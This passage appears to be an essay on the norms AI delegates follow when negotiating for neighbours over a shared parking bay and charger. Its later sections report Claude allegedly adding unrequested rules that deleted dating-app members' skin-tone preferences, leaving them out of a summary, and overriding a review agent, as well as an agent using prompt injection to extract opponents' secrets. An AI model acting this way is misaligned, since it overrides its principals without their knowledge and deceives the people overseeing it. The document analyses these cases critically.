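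Preferences also adapt to circumstances. A tenant who has never been allowed to use the bay may have stopped wanting it. An agent could instead serve the preferences she would have if she were better informed. That works when she has a fact wrong, but it doesn't help when someone takes up a new way of life and wants different things, though she has learned nothing that makes her old wishes mistaken. An agent that aims only to satisfy current preferences may learn to shift them towards ones that are easier to satisfy.

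The paper accepts that matching preferences is good enough for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people readily trade cost against comfort. It may not be enough for dividing up a parking bay if the delegate has to weigh Saturday parking against honesty, because Ana may have no rate at which she would trade one for the other.

### Following the norms of the role

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* proposes standards based on an AI system's role. Under these standards, a self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and a general-purpose assistant should live up to the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant admits uncertainty about what a person wants, and when a choice is hard, it helps her understand the options without pretending to know which is best. It may put her values ahead of an immediate request. It also respects other people, so it might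 try to dissuade her if she wishes someone harm out of anger, and refuse if she asks it to harm someone directly.

The best argument for this approach is that others can rely on a role without knowing the principal. If every delegate corrected misread terms, Ben's delegate would not have to check each word for a trap. A limited set of role norms is also easier to learn than everything the people affected might want.

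But it isn't obvious which role a delegate fills, and human professions differ. The American Bar Association's model rules forbid lawyers from knowingly making a false statement of material fact to the other side, but generally don't require them to volunteer facts that would help it. A lawyer for Ana needn't tell Ben that a cheap garage is about to open nearby. In 1986, though, the association's ethics committee said that if the other side accidentally leaves an agreed provision out of the final contract, a lawyer who notices should point it out and needn't ask her client first. Ben's mistake isn't quite the same, because the neighbours had never agreed about weekends. Still, a delegate that answered the remark about Saturdays with "Great, all settled" would come close to making a false statement.

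According to Realtid's *AI ska förhandla din lön*, a Swedish news report, Anthropic's researchers pointed out that American stockbrokers must seek the best available price for their clients, and that brokers and advisers must pass licensing exams. The researchers suggested that AI agents may need similar certification, along with a test of whether an agent has understood its client. Testing for understanding matters at least as much as certification, since the agents in Project Swap traded well but often misjudged which books people liked. But the duty to find the best price is owed to the client, and it gives no guidance about Ben's mistake.

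Following a role's norms can also leave the principal worse off. Clubic, a French technology site, reports that in Project Swap, agents instructed to make sure everyone got a book accepted a lower-ranked book twice as often as ruthless agents did. A role's norms can also be bad. If the companies that sell delegates agreed that a good delegate exploits every misreading, the norm would be clear and predictable but still unfair to Ben. People therefore need some way to judge a role's norms.

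### Acting on terms that each person could accept

Contractualism judges a rule by whether the people it affects could agree to it. Philosophers such as David Gauthier and Ken Binmore ask whether everyone would gain compared with a fair starting position. T. M. Scanlon asks whether anyone could reasonably reject the rule. Chloe has little to bargain with, so she might get almost nothing under the first test, but under Scanlon's she could reasonably reject a rule that left her no charger nights.

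*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* combines contractualism with the role view by proposing that the people concerned negotiate the standards for each role. In one of its examples, most users say they would enjoy a chatbot that can write copyrighted stories. Developers who added up those answers would build it. A contractualist might instead give the copyright holders a veto, because they could reasonably object to losing control of their work for other people's enjoyment.

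Ben has a strong objection to a rule that lets a delegate profit from a misreading it knows about. Ana also has a reason to reject that rule if she thinks beyond this deal. Suppose that whoever misreads a term loses 17 points and the other person gains 6, and that each neighbour is equally likely to make the mistake. If delegates stay silent, each neighbour loses an average of 5.5 points per mistake. A rule that made delegates disclose everything would be much easier to reject than one that only made them correct misreadings they know about. Full disclosure would force the woman selling her car for at least $12,000 to reveal her minimum price, whereas Ana's delegate can explain what "weeknights" means without revealing anything private.

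Agents can't consult everyone affected before each decision. One shortcut is virtual bargaining, where an agent works out what the parties would probably agree to if they could discuss the matter. *Resource-Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine et al., 2025) develops this idea, proposing that AI systems approximate such agreements with a set of shortcuts that give up some accuracy to save effort. Ana's delegate, for example, might follow a fixed rule for misread terms, imagine a short negotiation if no rule applied, and contact the neighbours if a mistake would be serious.

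The weakness of this method is that Ben hasn't agreed to anything. Ana's agent would decide what Ben would accept, and it could easily conclude that he would accept whatever suits her. People also disagree about what it is reasonable to reject. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* replies that this disagreement does little harm where each agent mainly affects its own user, because people can then use separate systems. Any rule that adds up utilities needs a common scale for everyone's preferences, and the paper argues that people can agree on norms more easily than on such a scale. But it concedes that disagreement is more dangerous when agents seriously harm others. The shared charger is a small example, because no one else can use it on a night when Ana's car occupies it.

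In this case, each view gives Ana's delegate a reason to correct Ben's mistake. The views differ on whether Ana may overrule it. If the delegate owes Ben only what the law requires, she can order it to keep quiet wherever the law allows. If it owes him more than that, she can't, although she can still negotiate for herself. A sensible default would be for the delegate to correct the mistake and tell Ana it has done so. If she has already ordered it to exploit such mistakes, it should hand the negotiation back to her instead of closing the deal.

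### Negotiating from explicit values

It is hard to justify a deal to someone with utility numbers alone, because the numbers leave out the reasons for a person's preferences. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) propose that AI systems and institutions use "thick models of value", which are structured descriptions of what people care about and why. They argue that aligning each AI system with its own user or operator is not enough, because institutions can distort what people want. For example, a user's desire for connection becomes engagement on a recommendation system, then daily active users for the company, then quarterly revenue in the market.

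They don't think plain text solves the problem either. Suppose a developer tells a system to "be helpful" and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam. The system could reasonably give the answers, refuse, or explain the concepts. The instruction doesn't explain how helpfulness relates to learning or honesty, so the system's choice may vary between conversations. Free text can also fill up with political slogans, or with suggestions from the system that the user merely accepted.

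Edelman and colleagues describe several ways to add structure without deciding which values people should hold. A designer can exclude aims that are only means to something else, such as acquiring wealth. She can require that a community actually practice a norm, or that people be able to justify it to one another. She can also ask whether a new value improves on an old one. If honesty conflicts with tact, for instance, respect for the listener may explain when each should take priority.

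In a method by Klingefjord and colleagues, a language model interviews people about difficult choices, such as how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. The interviewer looks for what participants would pay attention to in choosing a reply, such as whether it is kind or supportive, and does not ask whether they are "pro-life" or "pro-choice".

Edelman and colleagues include negotiation between AI agents among the uses for thick models. Giving reasons could help the delegates negotiate over the charger. Suppose Ana wants the charger so that she can drive to her mother's at any hour, and a half-full battery is enough for the trip. If her delegate explains this, the two delegates could agree that Ben plugs in once her car reaches 50 per cent. They could not have found this option from numbers for whole nights. The delegates could also give Chloe their reasons for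 any nights they asked her to release, and she could dispute those reasons.

The authors describe thick models as still mostly theoretical, with few implementations. Bargaining would test them harder than an interview does, because people who are bargaining gain by slanting their answers. Ben could invent a sick relative, which Ana's delegate would find harder to check than his mileage. A fluent but unsound justification could also persuade people, as the data analysts' readiness to adopt Claude's arguments suggests. A convincing trial would give some delegates only numbers and others reasons as well, let some principals profit from lying, and have everyone affected judge the deals before hearing the agents' explanations.

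### Anthropic's reported talks with lawyers

In October 2026, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic was consulting law firms about "negotiating norms" for agents whose users have conflicting interests. According to NDTV Profit, an Indian business site that summarised the article, two people familiar with the company's thinking said it wanted to learn how lawyers represent clients while respecting fair outcomes. Anthropic declined to comment, so the report rests on unnamed sources. The company did say publicly, in its April write-up of Project Deal, that policy and legal frameworks for AI models that trade on people's behalf do not yet exist.

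The company is reportedly considering how often an agent should check back with its user. A lawyer negotiates for a client but must let the client decide whether to settle. Agents can't copy this exactly, because a user who had to approve a hundred small deals would soon stop reading them. Ana could instead ask to hear about a deal only if it falls outside limits she has set, affects somebody without an agent, or depends on a mistake by the other side.

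Agents must also decide how far to trust other agents without becoming, in one source's word, "paranoid". Clubic reports that the agent that tricked its opponents into revealing secrets in the negotiation competition hid instructions in its messages, a method called prompt injection. But too much suspicion is also harmful, as when the copies of Claude with conflicting orders assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. Developers can make trust less risky by having a delegate treat the other side's messages as claims to check and never as instructions to follow.

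Anthropic has also reportedly explored a document, signed by the user, that confirms the agent's task and the rules it must follow. (Realtid attributes this detail and the other two questions to the same person, but Clubic attributes this detail to a different source.) Clubic compares the document to the mandate in French law. Under article 1984 of the Civil Code and the articles after it, one person gives another the power to act in her name, and the other may not exceed that power. However, the French mandate is designed for a person to hold, and an AI agent is not a person. If Ana's delegate exceeded its powers, Ben would need a rule that held Ana or the developer responsible.

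A signed mandate would let Ben's delegate check that Ana's delegate had the authority to give up her parking. It wouldn't prove that Ana understood what she signed or that her delegate would obey it. Ana would also need to keep her minimum terms out of the version that Ben's delegate sees. She couldn't use the mandate to give up nights that belong to Chloe.

### Overriding a legitimate wish

An agent can also enforce a norm that its principal has never accepted. *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'* (Pearl, 2026) describes a November 2026 dispute between Anthropic and Keeper, a matchmaking company. Keeper's chief executive, Jake Kozloski, accused Claude of secretly adding rules to the company's software that ignored members' stated preferences about skin tone, and of deliberately spoiling a model that estimates people's IQ.

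Keeper published a timeline drawn from its engineer's Claude logs, Slack messages and code history. In it, the company claims that a helper agent added skin tone to an existing restriction on 20 October. Mint's *Anthropic reacts as Claude accused of altering AI matchmaking startup's code* reports that two days later, Claude left skin tone out of a summary for Keeper's managers and told the engineer that it would keep skin tone preferences. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Insists Claude Isn't Secretly Sabotaging Code As Dating App Posts Receipts* (2026), a repost that gives Keeper's account in more detail, adds that a review agent recommended that a human decide, but another agent deleted the preferences anyway.

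By Keeper's count, about 6.5 per cent of members who had described the looks they wanted lost those preferences entirely. The code also discarded the whole preference when it mentioned skin tone along with something else, so a member who asked for light skin and blue eyes lost the preference for blue eyes too.

Edwin Arbus, a spokesman for Anthropic, replied on X that the company had not trained Claude to sabotage work. He said some of the reports looked like "overcaution", where Claude sticks too rigidly to rules it has made for itself during long tasks. He said users can ask Claude to review and remove such rules, and that Anthropic is working on the problem. Clubic's *Claude saboterait-il volontairement certaines tâches ?* reports that Anthropic had noticed the same behaviour in its own work.

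The two sides therefore agree that Claude sometimes follows rules nobody gave it, but disagree about intent. The evidence for sabotage is weak. Kozloski found the problem by asking a rival model, Google's Gemini 4 Neon, whether Claude had sabotaged the code, which is a leading question. He offered to show the evidence to independent researchers over a live screen share, but Mint reports that he had not released the logs behind the claim about the IQ model. The rule that removed skin-tone preferences also removed preferences about features that Keeper's model doesn't track, such as freckles, which looks more like a clumsy error than a deliberate attempt to impose a moral view.

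Breunig (2026), in *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage*, plausibly explains many such complaints. Users dislike frequent questions, so developers build models that make choices without asking, and a choice the user dislikes can look like sabotage. In his experiments, an offhand remark made Claude silently change several settings on the next run. He had similar trouble with other companies' models, including some with their safety training removed. He also warns that a model's confession proves little, because a model will usually apologise to an angry user even when it made a good choice.

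Hidden interference can also be deliberate. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it stated in the documentation that safeguards invisible to users would make the model less effective at certain kinds of AI research. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the secrecy "appalling" (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic apologised and reversed the decision. It also limited the research skills of Fable 5.2, but announced this at launch and told users which topics the model would pass to an older one. Breunig thinks the earlier secrecy is why many researchers now suspect the worst.

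People can reasonably disagree about whether Keeper's filters were legitimate. Members have a strong claim to choose whom they date, but some users on X were uneasy about a dating app that sorts people by race and IQ. Even if Keeper's critics are right about the product, none of the three views supports what Keeper describes. A good assistant may refuse to build something it considers harmful. If it refuses openly, the company can argue, change the plan or hire someone else. If it agrees and then quietly does something different, it takes the decision away from the company without the company's knowledge, and from members who never learn why their matches changed.

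A delegate should therefore record where each rule comes from, so that Ana can see whether the law, the association, the developer or the delegate itself introduced it. The delegate should suggest its own rules to her before acting on them, and drop them when the task ends. According to Freedom Bunker, Keeper found that a different agent had picked up the skin-tone rule on a new task a month later. That resembles the ban on Tuesday charging, where delegates copied a guess until it became a rule. An urgent risk of serious harm might justify stopping first and explaining afterwards, but would rarely justify pretending to continue.

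### Whose norms apply

Even an open refusal depends on a community's norms, which vary. Residents of one building may expect a seller to point out every scratch on a used bicycle, while those in another expect the buyer to look for them. If delegates from the two buildings trade, each could follow its own building's custom and still leave the other side feeling cheated. For ordinary customs like these, the delegates can state their assumptions before they agree on a price.

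Developers currently have a lot of influence over which norms agents follow. Anthropic describes *Claude's Constitution* as the final authority on its vision for the model. One document can give millions of users the same minimum protection, and anyone can read and criticise it. But most of the people it affects had no vote on it, including those who deal with Claude only because someone else's agent uses it. Clubic reports that France's competition authority has called for open standards for AI agents in commerce so that no dominant company can set the rules alone.

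Legislatures have a stronger claim to authority, but they can take years to act, and a national law is unlikely to cover red tags on chargers. A residents' association knows about the tags and can change its rules in an evening, but it may not represent everyone who has to follow those rules. If only flat owners can vote, they might decide that tenants must never use the charger, and every owner's delegate could then cite a properly adopted norm.

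*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues for many AI systems with different standards, negotiated for each use by the people concerned. That suits the bicycle case, where the two sides can settle their own terms, but it helps Chloe less if the owners refuse to negotiate with her. The paper also holds that when people use AI to exercise power over others, the AI's standards must be legitimate as well as fair. On that view, the local rule should normally decide who charges on which night, but the owners' vote alone can't justify shutting out the tenants. Ana's delegate should not secretly book nights for Chloe, since that would repeat the mistake Keeper complained about. It can tell Ana that the rule excludes people who had no say in it, and decline to help enforce it until they have one.
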